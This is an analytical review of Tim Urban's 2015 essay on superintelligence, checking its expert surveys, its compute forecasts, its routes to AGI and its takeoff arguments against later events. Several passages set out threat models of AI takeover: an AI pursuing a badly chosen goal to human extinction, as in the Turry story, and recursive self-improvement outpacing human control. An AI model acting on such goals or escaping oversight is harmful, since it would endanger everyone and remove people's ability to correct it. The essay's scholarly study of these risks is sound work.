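# Tim Urban's 2015 essay "The AI Revolution" and how its claims have aged

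## What the essay said and where its ideas came from

*The AI Revolution* is a two-part essay for general readers about artificial superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the best human minds. Tim Urban published it on Wait But Why, his blog of very long explanatory posts with stick-figure drawings. The first part, "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January 2015, and the second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", on 27 January. Urban argued that machines as capable as people might well arrive within a few decades, that vastly more capable ones might follow soon after, and that humanity would then probably either die out or become immortal.

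Urban came to the subject as an outsider. He and Andrew Finn had started the blog in 2013, and he had written about why we see no alien civilisations and about procrastination, in a series that later became a hugely popular TED talk (Tedium, 2022). In an interview with Y Combinator (2018), a firm that funds start-ups, he said he prepared for the AI essay by spending about two weeks reading three books and perhaps 200 articles and papers, and that he interviewed no one. On a scale of knowledge where the world's leading expert scores ten, he tries to get from a two or three to a five or six, then take readers through the same steps in a way they will enjoy.

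The three books are presumably the ones he recommends at the end of the essay: *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Our Final Invention* by the writer James Barrat, and *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil supplied the essay's reasons for expecting superintelligence soon and for welcoming it, and Bostrom and Barrat supplied most of its reasons for fearing it.

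### From 1750 to the intelligence explosion

The argument opens with a thought experiment in which a time traveller brings a man from 1750 to 2015 and shows him cars, phones and video calls. Urban suggests the shock might kill him. To give someone else an equal shock, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities, because a person from 1500 would not be shocked enough by 1750. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC who wanted to do the same would have to go back more than 100,000 years. The time needed for that much progress therefore shrank sharply from each period to the next.

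Kurzweil calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns. He argues that technological progress keeps speeding up because more advanced societies are better at making advances, and he estimates that the 21st century will bring 1,000 times the progress of the 20th. In the first part of the essay, which Gizmodo Australia republished, Urban writes that, given the evidence of history, this is "what we should logically predict". He attributes readers' doubts to their habits of extrapolating in straight lines and judging by the last few years. Those years may fall on a flat stretch of what Kurzweil calls an S-curve, where growth is slow, then rapid, then slow again as a technology matures. Urban thought that 2008 to 2015 had been comparatively flat, and that a new burst of growth "might be brewing right now".

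He then sorts AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is good at one kind of task, such as playing chess, filtering spam or translating text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can perform any intellectual task a human can. He borrows Bostrom's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and extends it to cover everything from a machine slightly smarter than humans to one trillions of times smarter. In 2015 ANI was widely used, but AGI and ASI didn't exist. The definition of AGI doesn't specify how well, reliably or cheaply the machine must do each task. That didn't matter in 2015, when no system came close, but it makes it hard to say whether AGI has arrived.

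According to Urban, getting from ANI to AGI required computers to match the brain's raw processing power, for which he used Kurzweil's estimate, and someone to work out how to turn that power into intelligence. He admitted that "no one really knows how to make it smart". The strategies he had come across were to copy the brain, to imitate evolution, or to build a computer to do AI research and rewrite itself.

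The rest of the argument depends on the idea of a computer that rewrites itself. Each time a system improves its own intelligence, it becomes better able to improve it again. This process is known as recursive self-improvement, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that might result. Urban adds Bostrom's point that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the whole spectrum of possible intelligence, though the distance looks enormous to us. A machine moving up that spectrum might therefore pass through the human range almost before anyone noticed. Urban also credits Vernor Vinge, who in a 1993 essay used the word "singularity" for the moment when our technology's intelligence exceeds our own. Urban mostly avoids the word because Kurzweil later confused its meaning by using it for a time of seemingly infinite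 technological progress.

### The balance beam and the expert camps

The second part begins with what it would mean to share the world with an ASI. Urban argues that the quality of its intelligence would matter more than its speed. A chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not build a skyscraper, or even understand that somebody had built one, and an ASI might be as far above us as we are above ants. He concludes that "there is no way to know what ASI will do", and that anyone who pretends otherwise has not understood the idea. Yet much of what follows describes in detail what an ASI would do, for good or ill. Even if those details are only examples, the claim that the outcome will be extreme is still a prediction.

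The central image of the second part is a balance beam, which Urban uses to present an idea of Bostrom's. Every species wobbles along the beam, and 99.9 per cent of them so far have fallen off into extinction. Bostrom calls extinction an attractor state, one that species tend to fall into and never leave. He thinks species immortality is another, on the opposite side of the beam, but nothing on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to reach it. ASI would bring it within reach, and would probably also knock humanity off the beam on one side or the other. The remaining questions are when this will happen and on which side we will land.

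Urban groups the experts by their views on when ASI would arrive. Kurzweil, Vinge, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the machine-learning specialist Jeremy Howard expected it soon. Bostrom thought that nobody had grounds for certainty either way. For the typical expert view, Urban cites a 2013 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

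Urban gives the sceptics very little room. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, psychologist Gary Marcus, computer scientist Ernest Davis and entrepreneur Mitch Kapor all believed that people like Kurzweil vastly underestimated the difficulty, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it likelier that nobody would ever achieve ASI. The first four share one sentence and Dreyfus gets another. The only sceptical argument Urban explains is that each step towards intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out exponential progress. A footnote mentions Kapor's $20,000 bet against Kurzweil's timeline. Later, Urban includes some jibes at Kurzweil ("the rapture of the nerds") and a one-sentence list of objections, including that he applies a hardware trend to software. Kurzweil gets a biography, a list of his inventions and a long description of the future he predicts.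 Urban himself guessed that probably three experts thought Kurzweil "way off" for every one who fervently agreed with him, so the space he gives each side does not reflect the balance of opinion. His source list does include the sceptics' articles.

Urban charted opinions on how soon ASI will come and how good or bad it will be. He reports that most people's opinions fell within a region he labelled the "Main Camp", and that over three quarters of the experts belonged to one of two groups inside it. This was his impression from reading, and he gives no count to support it.

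Urban calls the optimists' camp "Confident Corner". Kurzweil is his main guide to their views, and the camp also includes Goertzel and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. They expect ASI to cure disease, end hunger, halt climate change and reverse ageing, much of it through nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules. Kurzweil expects people to eventually merge with their machines and become wholly artificial. Urban was impressed that Bostrom accepts a superintelligence could do most of this. The camps differ in how confident they are that we will get there safely. Urban counted about 20 pages on the dangers in Kurzweil's book, which is over 700 pages long.

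Urban places the worried thinkers on "Anxious Avenue". Besides Bostrom and Barrat, the group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Urban cites warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Their concern is existential risk, meaning permanent devastation of the whole species and usually its extinction. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing marbles from an urn. Most are white and harmless, a few are red and do damage, and a black one would wipe us out. He thinks ASI is the most likely black marble so far. These people all feared a machine that would pursue a badly chosen goal with great competence, rather than one that would turn evil as machines do in films. Urban illustrates this fear with a short story about a handwriting machine called Turry. The most ambitious remedy in the essay is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would give the AI the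 goal of doing what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Urban judged it the best attempt he had read, but said he was not at all excited to stake the species on it.

Urban ends by asking for caution, since humanity will probably get only one chance, but then he wavers. If ASI could abolish death, he might die during any year of delay, and he admits that this makes future generations seem less important. He writes that he had been flip-flopping for a month, and that readers should be talking about ASI whatever they hope for.

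### Assertions, reports and illustrations

Urban was mostly summarising other people, so how to judge a claim in the essay depends on whose claim it was. Some are his own. For instance, he writes of the far-fetched strategies for building AGI that "at some point, one of them will work", and he cites nobody for it. Claims like that can be judged by what happened. Others are reports of what Kurzweil expects, what Bostrom fears or what the median expert answered. When a reported forecast fails, the mistake is first the forecaster's. Urban is responsible for reporting it accurately, for choosing fairly whom to report, and for endorsing it if he did, as with accelerating returns. He saw his job in much the same way. He told Y Combinator that when people ask for his stance on AI, he gives them one person's view and then another's, and adds that one "seems a little more credible to me, but who knows?"

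Illustrations are harder to judge. The first part builds up to a machine that reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child, produces a theory uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics within the hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban introduces this with the words "this could happen", so it is not a forecast, and a slower course of events does not refute it. One can still ask whether it gives readers a fair idea of the likely case. Urban is more open to that criticism because he had assured readers shortly before that everything to come was "real science and real forecasts of the future", yet he names nobody who had forecast the 90 minutes. Turry's story is also an illustration, but the reasoning Urban attaches to it is largely Bostrom's and can be judged right or wrong like any other argument.

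### Reception

The first part had about 22,000 shares on social media when the second came out five days later. In June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, recommended both parts. *Wait But Why* (Guan 2015), a short notice on its website, called them "a perfect primer for the layperson". The institute was not a neutral reviewer, since Urban had praised Musk's $10 million donation to it in a footnote. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the first part in its series of narrated course readings, which is better evidence of lasting use. Knowledge at Wharton counted Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. Urban told Y Combinator about two MIT students who credited his posts with their choice of career, one of them in AI. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and it doesn't show how many other readers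 changed their plans.

The most useful contemporary review is Luke Muehlhauser's *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (20 May 2015). Muehlhauser was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making superintelligent AI safe. He thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with them in general but went through them passage by passage, correcting details. Because he already shared Urban's conclusions, his agreement is weak evidence for them, but hostility can't explain his corrections.

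Most of those corrections address places where Urban had made the technology sound nearer, or the experts more united, than they were. Muehlhauser pointed out that whether progress as a whole was accelerating was heavily debated; it might be true of information technology and false of energy and transport. Urban had described each advance in narrow AI as another brick in the road to AGI, but Muehlhauser said many would turn out to be dead ends. The figure behind Kurzweil's "pretty good record" of prediction, 86 per cent correct, came from Kurzweil's own assessment, and independent graders arrived at a much lower one, though Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive. Urban was also surprised to find that Kurzweil's critics thought his future possible. He had relied on three books, two of them by futurists, and Muehlhauser replied that he had been listening to other futurists.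 Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would probably say that Kurzweil's future obviously could not happen.

Urban made the opposite error with the worried camp, understating its pessimism. He placed its members near the middle of his chart, as nervous but undecided. According to Muehlhauser, many of them were roughly 65 to 85 per cent confident that machine superintelligence would lead to human extinction, though he also knew people in the field who were more hopeful than anyone on Anxious Avenue.

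Muehlhauser left the point he considered most important for last. Urban had imagined developers building a powerful AI first and revising its goal for safety later. Muehlhauser doubted that this revision would be possible for most designs, and compared it to ordering a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable within three years. Windows wasn't designed to be that secure, so the expert's only hope would be to start with a system designed for security from the beginning. In October 2017 Muehlhauser added a note that this view was contentious and that some people who had thought about the problem for a long time were relatively optimistic.

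### What Urban has said since

Urban spent the next years mostly on other subjects. In *A Short History of My Last Six Years*, he describes how a project he began around 2016 kept growing and became *What's Our Problem?* (2023), a book about politics and how people think. He continued to discuss AI in talks and interviews. Speaking to Y Combinator in 2018, he compared human history to a 500-page book in which the industrial revolution starts on the last page, and said that page 501 would be either the best part of the story or the end of it. He worried that the people building AI were chasing success like everyone else, and thought that safety research would attract the cleverest people only once society treated safety researchers as heroes. According to CAFE, he explained on the lawyer Preet Bharara's podcast why he considers AI a more existential issue than climate change.

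A search found no retrospective by Urban on the essay, even from the years after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI into everyday use. The 2023 and 2024 posts listed for his site on ooh.directory, a catalogue of blogs, are about a presidential debate, working inside a headset, and the weeks around his book launch and the birth of his first child. He did discuss the road to AGI and "the dark paths of AI" for about 12 minutes of a 77-minute conversation on This Week in Startups, *Tim Urban on the path to AGI and trends in tech history* (2023).

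Urban's clearest statement since then is his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and that it is not too late to change course. On the book's website, Urban says it "may prove to be the most important book of our time". A publicity quotation is weak evidence of his considered view, and he still attributes the main claim to others, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares "believe we are nowhere near ready to make the transition to ...". He gives no probability or date of his own. But he calls the book "an urgent plea for us to save ourselves while we still can", and he does not mention the hope of living forever that had kept him wavering in 2015.

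## When human-level AI would arrive

Most of the dates in the essay came from a survey of experts or from Ray Kurzweil. Urban estimated one date himself, 2060 for the arrival of superintelligence, but later presented it as the experts' view.

### The surveys

Urban wrote that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences" when AGI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of those who replied, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many were critical of large claims about easy progress. Another 72 had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI, and most of them wanted the field to return to general intelligence. These two groups made up two thirds of the replies, and Müller or Bostrom had organised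 or hosted the conferences they attended. Only 26 replies came from the Greek AI association and 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

The questionnaire introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in place of AGI, which might have put some people off. HLMI meant a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and Urban reported all three correctly.

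Urban overstated the 90 per cent result when he told his teenage readers that over half of the experts were almost certain AGI would come within their lifetimes. Müller and Bostrom calculated the median without the 28 respondents who ticked "never" for that question, so half of those who named a year made up only 42 per cent of everyone who replied.

Müller and Bostrom's survey asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years of HLMI and within 30 years, but did not ask for a date. The median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. Urban guessed that the median respondent would have given even odds for a gap of 20 years, and added 20 to 2040 to get 2060. The guess was reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers crosses 50 per cent at about 19 years, and he told readers that he was estimating. Later in the essay, he drops that caveat, lists 2060 as the median respondent's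 prediction, and then writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060".

Muehlhauser recommended using only the most-cited researchers' answers, because many of the other respondents were not AI scientists. Their median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2050, ten years later than Urban's figure. Muehlhauser didn't think this made much difference, and for AGI it doesn't. The difference is larger for superintelligence, because the most-cited researchers gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would follow within 30 years, while the AGI conference-goers gave 90 per cent. Urban's calculation gives 2080 for superintelligence when it uses the most-cited group's answers. Urban wrote that Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for AGI and 2045 for ASI, were only a bit more ambitious than the median respondent's. They are 11 and 15 years earlier than Urban's figures, but 21 and 35 years earlier than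 those for the most-cited researchers, which are also rough because they come from 29 replies.

Urban also cited a poll by James Barrat, in which 42 per cent of respondents expected AGI by 2030, another 25 per cent by 2050, and 2 per cent never. Urban called the results "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's. Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran the poll at Goertzel's AGI conference in 2011. Mills counts 60 replies from over 200 registrations in *AGI-11 survey*, a summary for the research project AI Impacts. The question was about "AGI (however I define it)", so respondents could each have had a different machine in mind. People who attend a conference on building AGI rarely think it impossible, and the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from the next conference in the same series. The agreement between the two polls is therefore weak evidence.

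Müller and Bostrom's paper, which is on Urban's source list, also reports very different answers from another group, polled at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 participants, 41 per cent thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter standard than HLMI, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

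Nobody can score the 2040 forecast yet, because 2040 is still 14 years away. Müller and Bostrom themselves warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. In 2015, Urban told his readers that 2040 was "only 25 years from now".

### A brain for $1,000

The date for one of the essay's forecasts has already passed. Kurzweil had estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second (cps), and suggested that AGI could become a real part of life once $1,000 bought that much computing. In the part of the essay that Gizmodo Australia republished, Urban wrote that $1,000 bought 10^13 cps in 2015 and that computers were on pace to reach 10^16 cps for that price by 2025.

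That would be a thousandfold rise in ten years, or a doubling every year. But Urban supports it with Moore's law, which he states as a doubling about every two years. At that rate, the figure would rise only 32-fold, to 3.2 × 10^14 cps in 2025, and wouldn't reach the brain's until about 2035. He got the faster rate from Kurzweil's trend, in which $1,000 bought a trillionth of a brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. He doesn't seem to have noticed that the two rates are inconsistent.

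In 2025 a gaming graphics card was probably the best value in computing for $1,000. NVIDIA's RTX 5070 Ti went on sale that February at $749, according to Gulf News' *NVIDIA Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series opens new world of AI*. The card's speed depends on the precision of the calculations, meaning the number of bits used for each number. AI systems can work at much lower precision than most scientific programs, so chipmakers have added circuits that do many more calculations at low precision. The table scales NVIDIA's listed peak rates for the card to a price of $1,000.

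| | cps per $1,000 | Share of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban's figure for 2015 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 0.1% |
| 2025 card, 32-bit | 5.9 × 10^13 | 0.6% |
| 2025 card, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 2.3% |
| 2025 card, 8-bit | 4.7 × 10^14 | 4.7% |
| 2025 card, 4-bit | 9.4 × 10^14 | 9.4% |
| 2025 card, 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 1.9 × 10^15 | 19% |
| Moore's law from 2015 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 3.2% |
| Urban's forecast for 2025 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 100% |

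At 32 bits, the gain since 2015 is only about sixfold, well below even the two-year rule. The larger RTX 5080, which StorageReview lists at $999 and 56 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, offers almost the same performance per dollar. At 4 bits, the smaller card beats the two-year rule but reaches only about a tenth of Urban's forecast. The highest figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, is a fifth of the forecast. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

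The research group Epoch AI finds faster progress in the chips that AI companies buy. Since 2023 their performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year, after inflation, a rate that would multiply it roughly 54-fold over a decade. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Both figures imply growth somewhat faster than a doubling every two years, but much slower than a doubling every year. If gaming cards improved at 49 per cent a year from 2025, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in about 2031 at 4 bits and about 2038 at 32 bits.

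The brain figure is much less certain than any of this. Kurzweil took estimates for single brain regions and scaled them up by weight, which Urban himself called "a little iffy". Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain. If so, $1,000 of 4-bit computing had nearly reached that speed by 2025, assuming that such crude operations count. But his range for ordinary signalling between neurons and learning alone ran from 10^13, which Urban's $1,000 computer of 2015 already matched, to 10^17. One sceptic has put the whole brain at 10^21, about a million times what the 2025 card can do.

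So the forecast failed by Urban's own measure, but that measure is a weak guide to when AGI will arrive. Muehlhauser pointed out at the time that an efficient design might need far less computing power than the brain uses, and raw power was only half of what Urban thought AGI required. The $1,000 threshold has also mattered less than Urban or Kurzweil expected, because people mostly use advanced AI over the internet, on shared machines in data centres.

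### Kurzweil's other dates

Kurzweil's most famous prediction dates AGI to 2029. Urban's footnote says Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that AGI would not arrive before 2030. The actual bet, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), is narrower, and Kurzweil wins only if a computer passes a version of Alan Turing's test before the end of 2029. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the computer and with three people, without knowing which is which. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Any of the candidates may invent a life story.

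This is a demanding test, with 24 hours of interviews in all, but it measures conversation rather than the ability to do people's jobs. A computer that couldn't do an accountant's work could still win the bet for Kurzweil, while a far more capable one could be identified as a machine, and lose, by writing too fluently or showing too much knowledge.

The bet is still open. In 2014 some people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a different Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was not impressed, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they put the chance at 85 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers have also kept his date for AGI. Peter Diamandis, one of the optimists in Urban's Confident Corner,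 advertised an event with him in May 2026 by asking what the world would look like "when AGI arrives in 2029". This was promotion rather than analysis, but the date no longer looks absurd, as it did to many people in 2015.

Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecast has aged less well. Urban wrote that Kurzweil expected us to "get there by the 2020s", meaning that we would be able to build almost anything by arranging its atoms, from meat to tiny machines that hunt cancer cells. Muehlhauser could not tell which of Kurzweil's predictions this was, because Urban's footnote pointed to a page about something else. If it meant that kind of atom-by-atom manufacturing, he suspected that "approximately zero nanotechnologists" would agree. Three years of the decade remain and nobody has a general-purpose assembler, so the forecast will almost certainly fail unless AI produces a sudden breakthrough. Urban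 shares some of the blame because, although he granted that we might be misjudging the difficulty, he also wrote in his own voice that we were "on the verge of conquering" the field.

Urban wrote that if Kurzweil was right, people might be as astonished by 2030 as a time traveller from 1750 would be by 2015. He also reported Kurzweil's belief that the seven years to 2021 would bring as much progress as the whole 20th century. Progress in this sense has no unit, but some of it should show up in how much people produce. Growth of 2 per cent a year over the 20th century would have multiplied output per hour about sevenfold. The same rise in seven years would require growth of about 33 per cent a year.

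Output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run, and annual growth has not come close to 33 per cent since 2015. At 2 per cent a year, output per hour rises by about 35 per cent in fifteen years, far short of a sevenfold increase.

Economic statistics miss a lot, including most of the value of things people use for free, and they may lag behind a technology that companies are still learning to use. A computer that converses, writes software and proves theorems would astonish someone from 2015, but they would recognise the cars, the kitchens, the hospitals and most of the jobs. The man from 1750 had never seen an electric light. This fits Muehlhauser's objection that progress might be accelerating in information technology but not in energy or transport. The next three years could bring a great deal of change, but they would have to bring nearly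 all the change needed to match the 1750 comparison.

### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasts are spread more widely than the ones Urban reported, and much of the spread comes from differences in the question asked. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. In 2022, researchers had put that date at 2060. But when the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so it's difficult to see how both answers could be right. People may remember the awkward parts of a job when they think about a whole occupation, but forget them when they think about tasks in general.

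Even the earlier of those two dates, 2047, is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but that doesn't mean experts have become more pessimistic, because the 2023 question set a higher bar. It was about machines that beat humans at every task, while HLMI only has to match a typical person in most professions. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of profession or the ones most people work in.

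Urban's definition of AGI differs again, since it covers any intellectual task but no physical ones. As of December 2026, AI systems can do so many of these tasks that some people reasonably say AGI is here, while others point to the long projects that the systems still fail to finish. HLMI is easier to rule out, because much of the world's work is manual and no machine yet replaces a typical nurse, cook or plumber.

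Researchers' forecasts moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their date for the full automation of occupations came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and the same chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037. Metaculus users were more confident of an early arrival, though for a different milestone. On a question listed beside Barnett's, they gave a 96 per cent chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040.

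Expected dates for AGI have sometimes moved later, though. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says they moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Later that year they became more distant than they had been before those models appeared. Forecasts that change this much within a year can't be very precise. A milestone that requires AI to master every occupation is especially difficult to date, because it depends on when AI masters the hardest ones.

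## How AI would be built and how fast it would pass human level

Urban thought AGI required both computing power and a way to make the machine intelligent. He illustrated how hard the second would be with tasks that a small child finds easy. A computer could multiply two ten-digit numbers instantly, he wrote, but telling a dog from a cat was "spectacularly difficult".

### The hard tasks

Computers had passed the dog-and-cat test a year earlier. From September 2013 to February 2014, the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest in which programs learned from 25,000 labelled photos of cats and dogs and then sorted new ones. Pierre Sermanet won with a neural network that got 98.9 per cent right. Reading distorted letters was another of Urban's examples, and in 2014 Google announced that its software could read the hardest of its own distorted-text tests, the kind websites use to keep programs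 out, with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

The other tasks took longer. Urban wrote that a computer would fail miserably at describing a photograph of a black rock, because it would see only flat shapes in different shades. Programs could already write one-sentence captions for photos in late 2014, but they made a lot of mistakes. Detailed, mostly accurate descriptions became widely available in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload images. The model could also largely handle Urban's example of understanding a paragraph from a six-year-old's picture book, since it could read the words, look at the pictures and answer questions about both. People still argue about whether this is understanding, but the model would pass any test a teacher would set a six-year-old.

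Urban argued that calculus and translation were "mind-numbingly easy" for a computer because they were new to us, whereas evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting sight and movement. Muehlhauser roughly agreed but objected to the examples. He said that billions of dollars had not produced a program that translated as well as a mid-level human translator, and he expected none for at least ten more years. Language models probably reached that level slightly sooner for the most widely used languages. Of Urban's examples, movement has held up best, as robots are still clumsy in an unfamiliar kitchen.

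### Three routes to AGI

Urban's first route was to copy the brain. The most literal version is whole brain emulation, in which scientists would slice a brain thinly, scan the slices and run an accurate model of the whole brain on a computer. Urban wrote that scientists had recently done this for a 1mm flatworm with 302 neurons, and that an ant and then a mouse might follow. Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." The animal was presumably the roundworm *C. elegans*, and Urban may have been thinking of OpenWorm, a volunteer project whose simplified version of the worm's wiring had steered a Lego robot in 2014. In Gizmodo Australia's copy, the sentence now contains the words "not yet", apparently a later correction, but the claim that we have "conquered the tiny worm brain" remains a few lines later.

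Researchers have mapped much larger brains since then. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. But a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons respond to each other and how they change with experience. The worm's wiring diagram was published in 1986, and there still seems to be no generally accepted emulation of the worm. Muehlhauser predicted that scanning and neuroscience would hold emulation back long after computers were fast enough, and so far he has been right. Urban also repeated "optimistic estimates" that we would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030, which now looks very unlikely unless AI does most of the research.

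The second route was to imitate evolution. A program would set many candidate programs a task, combine the code of the best ones, discard the rest and repeat. Urban wasn't sure this could ever be fast enough, and nobody built today's leading systems this way. The idea is still used to help improve code. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1 per cent.

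That is also a small example of the third route, a computer that does AI research and improves itself. Urban thought this might be the most promising method, and wrote that most current models for reaching AGI relied on it. Muehlhauser questioned that claim ("They do? Says who?"). He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, with self-improvement taking over afterwards, and noted that almost nobody in 2015 was working on recursive self-improvement. People did build the language models of the next ten years, although by 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code.

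### How a language model learns

A developer starts with trillions of words of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the probability was one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model was certain and correct, the loss is zero.

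The program then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight in that direction. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. Learning grammar and facts improves the model's predictions, even though nobody programs them in. Similarly, a model that can do a calculation can predict its last line much more easily.

This first stage is pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and its attempts are scored by a person, another model trained on people's ratings, or an automatic check such as running a program to see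 whether it works. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Since 2024 developers have relied on it much more heavily, rewarding long chains of written reasoning that end in a correct answer.

Urban's one short passage on neural networks described a network that starts out knowing nothing, guesses at random, and strengthens or weakens its connections when told it was right or wrong, until it has "by itself" formed good pathways. That is a fair sketch of the principle, but he used it as an example of copying the brain and moved on within a few lines to slicing and scanning brains. Muehlhauser thought neural networks were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired insights AGI would need, since they dated from the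 1940s and resembled the brain only in the most basic sense. He was right about the resemblance, but neural networks still took AI further than any new insight from neuroscience.

Urban's example was a network learning to read handwriting, a narrow task in which a person marks the answers. He didn't foresee that training on one task, predicting text, could produce many abilities at once, or that the text itself could provide the correct answers. He also treated computing power and intelligence as two separate problems, whereas developers got much of the intelligence by training larger networks on more text. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That scale of computing is large by Kurzweil's standard,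 since a brain doing his 10^16 calculations per second would need about 300 years to do 10^26. But McCandlish's point was that people usually guess too high, and Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Urban's argument for a fast takeoff starts from Bostrom's point that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together in intelligence. Urban thought it "pretty obvious" that a machine would be at our level only "for a brief instant". He added that a machine with human-level intelligence would already have large advantages over people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2015 ran ten million times faster. A computer can also grow to any size, work without rest, accept upgrades and copy whatever one machine has learned to all the others.

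The second stage is recursive self-improvement. Urban drew intelligence as a staircase on Wait But Why, with chimps one step below people, and imagined a machine that took years to climb from the chimp's step to ours. Once it was two steps above us, it might need only hours per step, and at ten steps above us it might climb four steps every second.

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff from human level to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He models the speed as the effort going into improving the system, including the system's own effort, divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how hard the system is to improve. A machine that gets better at research adds to the effort, but the takeoff becomes explosive only if recalcitrance doesn't rise just as fast.

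We can see how much depends on this by supposing that a machine's ability doubles in the first 12 months and comparing three possibilities for the doublings that follow.

| Doublings completed | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes 12 months | Each takes 25% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 36 months | 46 months |
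| 5 | 23.3 months | 5 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 | 23.98 months | 10 years | 33 years |

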